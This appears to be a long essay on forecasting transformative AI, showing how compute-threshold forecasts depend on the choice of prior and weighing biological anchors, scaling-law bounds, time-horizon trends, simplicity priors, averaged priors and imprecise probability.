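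If r can lie anywhere between 10^-11 and 10^3, the early start lowers the probability that r is below one per billion years from 79% to 46% under a log-uniform prior. Under a flat prior over r, that probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.03%. Under a flat prior over 1/r, it stays above 99.99%. A factor of five matters under the log-uniform prior, which left the question fairly open, but makes no practical difference under the other two.

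The astronomer David Kipping replied in 2020 with an analysis meant to be acceptable to people with very different priors. He treated the time intelligence takes to evolve as another unknown, and he reported how strongly the evidence favors a fast origin of life over a slow one, rather than giving a single probability. The evidence favored a fast origin by a factor of at least 2.8, or 8.7 if one accepts disputed chemical traces of earlier life.

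This is a sensible way to report weak evidence, since readers can multiply their own odds by 2.8, but they still need odds to start from. Someone who thought a slow origin a million times more probable would now think it about 360,000 times more probable. Failed training runs are even less informative about whether the requirement is 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP, because the factor is exactly one, which leaves the odds unchanged.

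### Twelve more orders of magnitude

To do better, a forecaster needs evidence about training runs that nobody has carried out. The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo tried to supply some in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a thought experiment in which a fairy visits the Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as before, but they spend 10^35 FLOP where they actually spent 10^23 on AlphaStar or GPT-3. Kokotajlo asks how likely transformative AI is to arrive by the end of 2020 or, in effect, how likely 10^35 FLOP is to be enough with 2020's algorithms.

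He describes five projects that could use the budget:

- A version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain learns to play all 30,000 games in an online store, and also to predict text, images and video. That takes about 10^34 FLOP.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3, works in large organized teams of copies. Developers breed the most successful teams over 50,000 generations.
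- Developers rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's figure for this is 10^41 FLOP, so they would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained animals, making big brains cheap to run and rewarding intelligence directly.
- Engineers let a search program invent designs and test them in simulations that use a million times more compute than today's.
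- Neuroscientists simulate a rough copy of a scanned brain for a year, at a cost of about 10^25 FLOP, and adjust the details over ten billion attempts.

Kokotajlo could hardly imagine all five failing. His reasoning gave a 99% chance that at least one would succeed, which he lowered to 90% out of caution. He read Cotra's distribution as giving about 50%. He calculated that someone who moved from 50% to 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, instead of around 2050 as Cotra did.

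Unlike a failed run, this evidence bears on the high end of the range. It is much less certain, though, because nobody has run any of the five projects at that scale, and they could all fail for a common reason, such as a lack of suitable training environments. The evolution project, the brain-sized AlphaStar and the simulated brain all take their scale from biology. A forecaster who rejects such comparisons has only the language models and the engineering search left, and must rely on Kokotajlo's confidence that they would be transformative.

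### Where the excluded probability goes

The ten-year difference also depends on how the forecaster redistributes the probability. Suppose they had given 20% to the first six orders of magnitude above 2020's runs, 30% to the next six and 50% to everything beyond. Kokotajlo's argument persuades them to cut the last figure to 20%, leaving 30 percentage points to reassign. If they spread these in proportion, the first six orders of magnitude rise to 32% and the next six to 48%, which brings the early dates closer. If they give all the points to requirements near the new limit, the next six rise to 60% but the first six stay at 20%, so the early dates come no closer.

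Kokotajlo favored spreading the ruled-out probability over all the remaining values. He compared the problem to guessing how much steel a local bridge will need, knowing only that it's between a hundred and a billion tons. On learning that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, one should rule out the larger figures and raise the probability of all the smaller ones, including the very small ones.

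One critic replied that showing how to build something for a trillion dollars is no reason to think it can be built for a million. Another offered a game with two coins. If the first coin lands heads, the score is 1. If it lands tails, the second coin decides between 2 (heads) and 3 (tails). The scores 1, 2 and 3 start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A player who sees that the second coin landed heads can rule out a score of 3. Spreading that score's 25% over the other two in proportion to their starting probabilities would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the second coin's result is not evidence about the first.

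Both sides are right about their own examples, because the player learns different things in the two cases. If a truthful referee announced only that the score was not 3, then 67% and 33% would be correct. The referee would announce this whether the score was 1 or 2, so the announcement doesn't favor either. Seeing heads on the second coin halves the odds in favor of 1, because heads is certain if the score is 2 but only 50% likely if it is 1.

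So if forecasters learned only that 10^35 FLOP is enough, they should spread the probability in proportion. But they actually have an argument that some particular, rather wasteful approaches would work at 10^35. The coin critic's hopes for a low requirement rested mostly on surprises, such as techniques that reinforce each other, and an argument about brute force had little bearing on those. This critic accepted a small increase at the low end and thought the right answer lay somewhere between the two methods.

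Kokotajlo's best reply was that putting 60% on the six orders of magnitude just below the limit and very little just above it requires great confidence about where the threshold lies. He saw no reason to think eleven orders of magnitude far more likely to be the answer than thirteen, and thought his argument worked almost as well with ten as with twelve. Someone who is 80% confident that twelve would be enough should therefore be at least 50% confident in nine and perhaps 25% confident in six. One critic defended the sharp drop above twelve, arguing that if twelve were not enough, something would be badly wrong with the whole approach and a thirteenth would be unlikely to fix it.

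The two forecasters now disagree much less, because their dispute was mainly about a range of compute that developers have already crossed. Measured in 2020's FLOP, effective compute had grown by about 7.7 orders of magnitude by 2026, if algorithms became six times as efficient each year. Suppose that the systems of 2026 don't count as transformative, and that each forecaster had spread the probability evenly within each block of six orders of magnitude. The one who spread the points in proportion now gives a 63% chance that the remaining 4.3 orders of magnitude will be enough, and the one who concentrated them near the limit gives 68%. Both still rely on the 20% they originally gave to requirements beyond 10^35 FLOP, which came from the thought experiment and which no failed run has tested.

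### A bound from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used measurements of language models instead of brains to look for an upper limit. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach. Its main premise is that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a competent person's, the model must be at least as competent. The reverse does not hold, since a program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use. Imitation may therefore be harder than competence requires, so the method gives an upper limit and not a central estimate.

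A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. The one that Barnett and Besiroglu used is

loss = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms measure the gap between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. They also measure how much evidence each token of the model's writing gives an ideal judge that a machine produced it. A judge who starts undecided and stops when 90% sure needs, on average, about 1.76 divided by the gap.

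With 10^25 FLOP divided optimally between parameters and data, the gap is about 0.137, so an ideal judge needs about 13 tokens. Human judges are slower, by a factor of 53 according to the median guess in a poll of Epoch AI's staff. At that rate, a person would need about 680 tokens, or roughly a page.

The next step is to decide how much text the model must produce without the judge detecting it. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the task, since a model that could write them convincingly would probably be transformative. Another internal poll put the required length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with 80% confidence. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000. According to the formula, the gap shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, so fooling the judge over ten times as much text takes 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. The middle values give a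 limit of about 10^34.7 FLOP.

That slow improvement makes the limit extremely sensitive to the two guesses. A required length of 2,000 tokens lowers the limit to 10^28 FLOP, and 222,000 tokens raises it to about 10^41. This range almost exactly matches the spread of Cotra's six central values, although the method does not involve the brain. The polls also relied on an assumed bell curve over the logarithm of the length. The method therefore still depends on a prior, but over lengths of text instead of amounts of compute.

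People can test these guesses. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with the ideal judge would measure the factor that Epoch AI had to guess. If the experiment made the uncertainty about that factor ten times smaller, it would remove 6.5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about compute. People could also test the method by using it to predict how much compute it takes to master chess or Go, where the answer is known. No such test can show that the scaling law will hold for another ten orders of magnitude, or that 21,000 tokens is the right length.

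The problem of failed runs also affected this method. Its distribution gave some probability to requirements below 10^25 FLOP, a level developers had already reached. Barnett and Besiroglu considered cutting off that part and rescaling the rest, but they disliked how the density would then jump from zero to its full height at 10^25. They thought most people would also lower their probability for requirements slightly above 10^25, but they found no principled way to do so.

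Epoch AI settled for a model in which transformative AI can arrive some time after compute becomes sufficient. It arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training run, and Epoch AI set the rate to double with each tenfold increase. A year without success at 10^25 FLOP is then mild evidence against requirements a little above 10^25, and hardly any evidence against very high ones. This is more realistic than a sharp threshold, because developers need time to find out what a given amount of compute can do. But the speed at which the rate rises determines how far above the compute already tried the failures count as evidence, and that speed can't be estimated from the failures. Epoch AI chose a value that gave a reasonable amount of smoothing.

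Epoch AI also had to turn a limit into an estimate. For each limit above 10^25 FLOP, it multiplied the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 by five sevenths, so a limit of 10^35 became a requirement of about 10^32. The resulting forecast, from 2023 and early 2024, had a median of 2029 and gave transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030 and 91% by 2100. One reader thought the method's compute requirements were too high because they were based on training transformative AI mainly by having it imitate people, when more efficient methods were available. The scaling law can't show how far below the limit those methods would bring the requirement.

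### From a compute threshold to capability trends

Forecasters still use the biological figures. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, needs a value for the effective compute that would let AI do every task people are paid for. It uses 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Both the value and the range come from Cotra's report, although Epoch AI had published the Direct Approach two years earlier.

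GATE assumes that AI could already do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, when the largest training run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that this share grows as compute approaches the amount required for full automation. With the default settings, the easiest of the remaining tasks needs a training run of about 10^30.6 FLOP. If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year from 2025, it would reach that level in the spring of 2028. Economists could therefore check the model long before full automation. If AI took over a substantial new share of work in 2026, either the full requirement would have to be lower than the model assumes or the gap between easy and hard tasks wider. An optional part of GATE similarly lets investors revise their beliefs about the requirement as they watch automation spread.

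Other forecasters have dropped the compute threshold. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published its AI Futures Model, which uses a measure from the evaluation group METR called the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. The forecaster chooses a horizon at which AI could take over programmers' work, and the model projects how growing effective compute will lengthen the time horizon until it reaches that level.

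Time horizons make much better use of the evidence than a compute threshold, under which GPT-3 and the best model of 2026 both count only as failures to reach advanced AI. The difference between the two models' time horizons helps to show how fast systems are improving. Estimating this trend requires no comparison with brains, although time horizons are measured in human working time.

The forecaster still has to decide what horizon is enough and on what scale to spread the uncertainty about it. In an invented example, systems can now complete ten-hour tasks, the horizon doubles every four months, and the required horizon is between ten hours and 20,000 hours (about ten years of work). The table gives the median wait for three priors. The last column instead assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, since the AI Futures Model allows for later doublings to be easier.

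| Variable with a flat density | Median required horizon | Median wait, steady doubling | Median wait, accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10,000 hours | 40 months | 26 months |
| Logarithm of hours | 450 hours | 22 months | 18 months |
| 1/hours | 20 hours | 4 months | 4 months |

The priors' estimates of the required horizon differ by as large a factor as before, but the dates are all within about three years of each other. The whole range spans only 3.3 orders of magnitude, which systems would cross in under four years on this trend.

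Steady doubling treats the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks as equal to the step from one-year to two-year tasks. The log-uniform prior makes the same kind of assumption when it gives every order of magnitude equal probability. METR's measurements support the assumption only for the task lengths it has tested. A person who can manage a one-year project can perhaps manage a two-year one without learning much more, so later doublings may be easier. But very long projects may require abilities that short tasks never test.

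The choice matters most at the top of the range. With steady doubling, raising the upper limit from 20,000 hours to 20 million adds 40 months to the time needed to reach it. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the system reaches any finite horizon by then and the upper limit hardly affects the forecast. The forecaster has removed the dependence on the limit by assuming that the trend keeps a particular shape well beyond the longest tasks anyone has measured.

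## Responses when ignorance does not fix a prior

Formal rules don't determine which variable should have the flat density, and failed training runs can't, but people still have to plan for advanced AI. Many spread their probability over a wider range of dates, which they consider humble. Others average several priors, keep a set of priors, or deny that a probability distribution can represent ignorance.

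### Whether self-doubt should move the median

Humbali, the advocate of humility in Yudkowsky's dialogue, thinks he has an airtight argument that self-doubt alone, without any new fact about AI, should move Yudkowsky's median for AGI later. He says Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI well before 2050, Open Philanthropy's median, and so puts more probability on each year in which AGI might arrive. That gives Yudkowsky's distribution lower entropy, and Humbali holds that anyone who might be wrong should move toward higher entropy.

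In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away, and who is therefore about 99% sure that there will be no AGI for a thousand years. Nobody can be as uncertain as possible about both which year AGI will arrive and whether it will arrive within thirty years. On the first question, this forecaster has about 18.5 bits of entropy, while someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next sixty years has 5.9. (One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin.) On the second, the person with the sixty-year range has a full bit, while the forecaster is 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive in that time and so has less than a hundredth of a bit.

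Humbali then retreats to a median of thirty years. He says that someone with a wider distribution would be overconfident that AGI won't arrive in that time, and someone with a narrower one would be overconfident that it will. He calls this median the base rate that everyone should fall back on when they doubt their own models. But the same reasoning works for any number of years. A median of ten years, for example, makes a person as uncertain as possible about whether AGI will arrive in the next ten.

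Since the 1980s, AI forecasters have also tended to predict a wait of thirty years, an observation Yudkowsky credits to Charles Platt. Humbali admits that he adjusted his own figure toward the opinions of people he spends time with, and such opinions can change quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports that by early 2026 the discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that a forecast centered on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

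Another, simpler flaw in Humbali's argument is that higher entropy doesn't always mean a later median. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the period from 20 to 30 years from now, which gives an entropy of 3.3 bits and a median of 25 years. Starting the period now instead raises the entropy to 4.9 bits but lowers the median to 15 years. Keeping the start at year 20 and moving the end to year 60 raises the entropy to 5.3 bits and the median to 40 years.

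His best reply would be that AGI has more room to arrive late than early. If someone expects it in ten years, it can arrive at most ten years sooner than expected, but any number of years later. This is true if every year counts equally. But if every tenfold increase in the waiting time counts equally, the most spread-out distribution between one day and a thousand years has a median of about twenty months.

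Maximum entropy needs a reference measure for dates, just as it does for compute. In *davidad's shortform*, davidad suggests calling the method the principle of minimum updating, because it moves as little as possible from that measure. According to davidad, Humbali confuses measures with priors in both directions. He assumes that equal lengths of calendar time must be equally probable, and later treats his own prior as a neutral standard for judging other people's confidence. Equal probabilities make sense for a shuffled deck because relabeling the cards leaves the situation unchanged, whereas reversing the order of the years would change it.

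A reader tried to avoid choosing a measure by using a number's binary digits. One can locate any number in a range by repeatedly asking whether it lies in the upper or lower half of what remains. If both answers are always equally likely, the result is a flat density. davidad replied that the questions already depend on a choice of measure, because someone has to decide where to split the range. For a compute requirement between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, the first question could be whether it exceeds 5 × 10^40, the midpoint on a linear scale, or 10^33.5, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The right series of questions can produce any smooth distribution.

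### Falling back on simple hypotheses

Yudkowsky invited readers to refute Humbali themselves. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in a long comment, in which he asked where a forecaster's mistake might lie.

If forecasters misread an observation, they should undo the update they made on it, which takes them back toward their prior. If they misjudged how well a hypothesis predicted the evidence, they should correct that judgment, but they can't know in advance which way the correction will go, or they would have made it already. Soares thinks forecasters go wrong far more often because they never considered the right hypothesis. In that case, they should ask what the possibilities they failed to imagine probably have in common. For example, he expects that however the first AGI uses computation, the amount a human brain uses will look irrelevant.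 This may well widen a forecast, but only to make room for likely kinds of surprise.

Soares also denies that the prior should have maximum entropy. He prefers a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, because a person with a maximum entropy prior can't learn. Suppose someone considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely. After twenty heads in a row, they will still give a 50% chance to another, because as many sequences continue with heads as with tails. Now suppose they instead start with a probability of one in a thousand that the coin always lands heads, which is a simple hypothesis, and give the rest to a fair coin. After twenty heads, they will be 99.9% sure that the coin always lands heads.

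This is a good argument against spreading probability evenly over everything. But a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its description, and the length of that description depends on the language. The table applies this prior to the fifteen orders of magnitude between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, using four invented languages.

| How the language describes an order of magnitude | Probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
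|---|---|
| A code of four digits for each | 27% |
| The exponent in binary, with a marker for its length | 48% |
| One digit for each order of magnitude, counting up from 1 FLOP | 94% |
| One digit for each order of magnitude, counting down from evolution's 10^41 FLOP | 0.05% |

The last two languages are peculiar, but so is a flat density over 1/FLOP, and ruling them out requires judging which descriptions are natural.

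Simplicity priors depend on the language used to describe the hypotheses, but their defenders can cite a theorem that limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, a program of fixed length can translate one into the other, so switching languages lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of that program. With enough evidence, the difference stops mattering. However, a translator of just twenty binary digits allows probabilities to differ by a factor of a million, and failed training runs don't distinguish between the compute requirements they haven't ruled out.

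Soares has a stronger defense, because he applies simplicity to theories of how the world works, not to a single unknown number. Such theories can be tested against a great deal of evidence, so people who measure simplicity in different languages should come to agree on them, and opinions about AI then follow from the theories. He thinks Yudkowsky's case works this way, since it rests on a few simple regularities. But Carl Shulman argued in another comment on the same post that forecasts should give compute the most weight, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while research labor has grown by only a few. That regularity is about as simple as the ones Yudkowsky uses. Deciding which regularity matters more requires evidence about what drives progress in AI, and someone who has that evidence is no longer forecasting from ignorance.

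The participants in the 2025 forum debate about how far a wild argument should move a person came closer to describing how people reason in practice. The one who wanted such arguments to count for little thought that forecasters start with vague hunches, loose comparisons and "high-entropy priors over spaces that seem reasonable", so a detailed but implausible model only adds one more unlikely hypothesis. The other thought the biological anchors deserved more weight because they were at least more informative than intuition about how close AGI is. Neither explained how to tell which spaces are reasonable, although the four-variable table shows how much depends on that choice.

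Another participant objected to calling any of this humility. Time has no end, so no distribution can spread evenly over all of it, and every usable distribution is already infinitely more informative than an even spread. Widening one slightly therefore doesn't make the person who holds it noticeably more humble. The participant suggested choosing a prior using only the simplest arguments about AI, then distrusting long arguments that lead far from it. This is probably the most practical version of the appeal to simplicity, but its starting point comes from arguments about AI.

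### Averaging the candidates

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year, this person hears how much work and computation has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what they should believe, and he doesn't make them choose between calendar years, researcher-years and compute as the measure of effort. He gives each of the three an initial weight of 30%, and gives 10% to AGI being impossible. His central estimates for 2036 were 4%, 8% and 15%, so the average is

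0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%.

Davidson also adjusts the weights for the failures so far. With his central inputs, the chance of AGI not arriving by 2020 was 82% if effort is measured in calendar years, 65% in researcher-years, about 61% in compute, and 100% if AGI is impossible. Multiplying the weights by these figures and rescaling gives roughly 34%, 27%, 25% and 14%, which lowers the average to a little over 7%. His published figure is higher, at 8%, partly because he gave some weight to counting from 2000.

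He says he set the initial weights by intuition. Indifference could not have supplied them, because the weights it gives depend on how one lists the options. Before any adjustment for failures, weighting the four options equally gives 6.8%. Splitting the probability equally between "possible" and "impossible", then dividing the first half equally among the three measures, gives 4.5%. Counting physical compute, effective compute and spending as separate measures, each with an estimate of 15%, and weighting all six options equally gives 9.5%. The weights are a prior over priors, and Shackel's objection to averaging over chords applies to them too.

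The best reply is that these answers don't differ much. If impossibility has a weight of 10%, the average stays between 3.6% and 13.5% whatever the other weights are. Davidson's low and high forecasts are 1% and 18%, but the weights explain only part of that range. His low forecast gives compute no weight and impossibility 20%, while his high forecast gives researcher-years and compute a combined 80%. Applied to his central estimates, these two sets of weights give 4.4% and 9.6%. The rest of the difference comes from the first-trial probability and the start date.

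Averaging is therefore reasonable when the answers already nearly agree. The four variables for compute give answers that don't, and removing just one variable cut the average by half.

### Keeping a set of priors

A forecaster who can't defend any weights could refuse to assign them and use *imprecise probability*, which represents an opinion with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory at length, and the philosopher James Joyce has defended it as the proper response to unspecific evidence. An event's *lower probability* is the smallest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. For the claim that 10^30 FLOP is enough, the four priors give a lower probability of about 10^-11 and an upper probability of 99.99%.

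The range of answers from a set of priors accurately shows how much depends on the variable, but it rules out almost nothing. New evidence doesn't help much, because each prior in the set updates separately. After runs of 10^34 FLOP have failed, the probability that the next four orders of magnitude are enough still ranges from 0.1% to 99.99%.

The *vacuous prior*, the set of all possible distributions, is the extreme case. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) describes this as the model that people implicitly adopt when they call a quantity simply unknown, though investigators must rarely be that ignorant. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) points out that no data can narrow this set under the usual way of updating. However many times in a row a coin lands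 heads, the set still includes a prior that puts so much probability on the coin favoring tails that the run barely changes it.

Walley's remedy was to exclude priors that evidence barely changes. For repeated trials, he allowed any initial estimate of the chance of success but gave each one the weight of only one or two imaginary observations. Suppose we treat each year since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI. In 1956, the probability of success within ten years could be anything from 0 to 100%. After seventy failures, the upper probability for the next ten years is 12.5% if each prior is worth one observation, and 23% if it is worth two. The lower probability remains zero, because the allowed priors include initial estimates arbitrarily close to zero, and the failures give no reason to raise them.

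The continuous version of Laplace's rule also gives 12.5%, so this seemingly neutral estimate is the highest probability in Walley's set. The set narrows only because we chose how many imaginary observations each prior is worth. If each is worth ten, the upper probability is 72%. The upper probability also depends on the start date, and counting from 2012 with one imaginary observation gives 42%.

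### When learning makes the range wider

The philosopher Roger White objected that wide sets of priors also give bad results when updated on evidence that seems irrelevant. His example used a coin with writing painted over its faces, but the same problem can arise with compute. Suppose a fair coin "matches" the truth about AI if it lands heads and 10^30 FLOP is enough, or if it lands tails and 10^30 FLOP is not enough. Before anyone looks at the tossed coin, all four priors give a match a probability of exactly 50%.

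If the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if 10^30 FLOP is enough, so its probability ranges from 10^-11 to 99.99%. If the coin lands tails, the range is from 0.01% to almost 100%. The forecaster therefore knows before looking that either result will replace a precise 50% with a range that covers nearly every probability. Someone with only the log-uniform prior avoids this, because their 50% would change to 27% after heads or 73% after tails, and those average to 50%.

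This effect is called *dilation*. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) derives it for a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, where a probability of 1/2 widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. To solve this, it proposes adding degrees of confidence about the members of the set, which brings back something much like the weights the forecaster couldn't defend.

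Changing the updating rule can produce the opposite oddity. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that some rules narrow the range whatever one observes. It is then hard to see why one needed the observation before narrowing the range. Choosing a rule also amounts to making an assumption about how information came to be missing, which itself requires knowledge.

Defenders of imprecise probability can answer that the forecaster loses no knowledge about AI from the toss. The forecaster had no idea whether 10^30 FLOP was enough, and still has none. The original 50% came entirely from knowing that the coin was fair, which no longer helps once the coin has landed. This seems right as an account of what the forecaster knows, but dilation can still lead to bad decisions.

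*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that, in cases of this kind, ignoring information can be better than updating a set of distributions on it. Suppose 90% of a factory's parts are sound, and every part has a red or blue label whose meaning the inspector doesn't know. An inspector who ignores the labels can call every part sound and be right 90% of the time. An inspector who considers every possible connection between color and quality finds that, for either color, the chance that a part is sound could be anything from 0 to 100%. The rule with the best worst-case result is then to guess at random, which is right only half the time.

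### Decisions on which the priors agree

Decisions don't always require a single probability. Suppose a precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, and would be useful only if 10^30 FLOP is enough. It is worth taking if the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough is above 5%. Earlier, four fairly natural ways of describing the requirement gave probabilities of 14%, 27%, 31% and 45%. A forecaster who keeps all four priors should take the precaution, because each probability is above 5%. If the precaution cost 30% of the loss, it would be worth taking under only two of the priors.

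The set with all four variables from the original table is much less useful. If the loss would be $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the set's lowest probability, 10^-11, gives an expected loss of only $1,000. The precaution is therefore worth buying under every prior only if it costs less than that. A forecaster who wants guidance has to exclude the most extreme priors and needs reasons for doing so.

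The forecaster could also choose the option with the best worst case. For the precaution, the worst case is that 10^30 FLOP is enough, so the forecaster buys it. For an investment that pays off only if 10^30 FLOP is enough, the worst case is that it isn't, so the forecaster declines. The forecaster therefore acts as if early AI were nearly certain in the first decision and nearly impossible in the second. This may be acceptable for someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster, but it's a poor way to divide a research budget.

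The philosopher Toby Ord makes a practical case for wide uncertainty in *Broad timelines*. Even Kokotajlo, known for his early forecasts, gives transformative AI only a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, with 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Ord argues that people should plan for this whole range, not just its middle. For example, he puts a one-in-five chance on transformative AI arriving before a book could have any effect, which leaves 80% of the book's expected value.

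Ord's conclusion about the book holds under several of the compute priors. Suppose the book takes two years to write and effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. The chance that advanced AI becomes affordable before the book comes out is about 20% under the log-uniform prior, 24% under the log-log prior and practically zero under a flat density over FLOP. Only a flat density over 1/FLOP, which puts the chance at 99.9%, gives a strong reason not to write the book.

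Agreement that a project is worthwhile does not show that it is the best one available. A commenter on Ord's essay accepted the case for a broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on early dates. The commenter argued that work on early scenarios has more leverage because the world will have changed less and the risks are higher, and gave a 50% probability to the full automation of AI research within five years. Comparing two projects this way requires knowing how much more likely the early scenario would have to be for work on it to be the better choice, and whether it is that likely. People with different priors can agree that the book is worthwhile and still easily disagree about whether the early scenario is likely enough.

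### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton thinks the paradoxes of indifference arise because people try to represent ignorance with probabilities. He accepts the truism that a person with no reason to prefer one possibility to another shouldn't prefer it, but he rejects the traditional principle's further assumption that this person should therefore give the two equal probabilities.

Norton then asks how strongly someone with no evidence should support each claim, and imposes two conditions. First, the support for a claim should not depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. The range from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP should have the same support whether we treat it as one case or split it into four orders of magnitude. Second, a claim and its negation should have equal support, because someone who knows nothing about the claim also knows nothing about its negation. He concludes that every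 claim that could logically be either true or false has the same degree of support, which he calls I.

No probability distribution has this property. If we divide the possible requirements into three ranges (10^26 to 10^31, 10^31 to 10^36, and 10^36 to 10^41 FLOP), each range has support I, and so does the claim that the requirement is in one of the first two. If I were a probability, the probabilities of the first two ranges would add up to that of the combined claim, so I would equal 2I. That requires I to be zero, but then the three ranges would have a total probability of zero instead of one.

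Other philosophers have tried to save the principle by restricting it to cases that meet some condition. Norton replies that a person may not know whether the condition holds, and will then need some other account of what to believe. His own account avoids this problem. It also explains why a flat density seemed equally justified for every variable, since the variables are all alike under ignorance.

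Representing ignorance by I gives no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, because the formula F(C(t)) needs a number for F and I is not a probability. Failed training runs don't help, since every claim they leave open presumably still has support I. Norton's conditions also give equal support to "the compute needed is below 10^30 FLOP" and "the compute needed is below 10^40 FLOP", although the second must be true if the first is.

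Norton acknowledges that some people find equalities of this kind intolerable, and refers them to a 2019 article by the philosopher Ben Eva. In Eva's alternative, a person can be more confident of one claim than of another without having a number for either. Ignorance then means having no opinion about which of two mutually exclusive claims is more likely, rather than considering them equally likely. The forecaster is more confident that the requirement is below 10^40 than that it is below 10^30, but does not compare the range from 10^26 to 10^30 with the range from 10^30 to 10^34. These judgments are too weak to generate a paradox or a forecast, because they only support claims that everyone already accepts, such as that AGI is more likely to arrive by 2040 than by 2030.

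Yudkowsky objects to doing without probabilities because a person's plans inevitably give some futures more weight than others, so anyone who acts behaves as if they had a distribution. But a single decision reveals much less than a whole distribution. Someone who buys a precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is acting as if the probability were above 5%, which is compatible with both 14% and 45%. Only a long series of decisions would reveal a precise figure, and few people make that many decisions that depend on when AGI arrives.

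Comparisons are also useful when a forecaster has evidence for some of them. Suppose there were good reason to think that no order of magnitude is more likely to contain the requirement than the one below it. The lowest four of the fifteen orders of magnitude would then hold at least 4/15 of the probability, so the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough would be at least about 27%. With thirtyfold annual growth in effective compute, developers would reach that level in less than three years. If each order of magnitude were instead at least as likely as the one below it, that chance would be at most about 27%.
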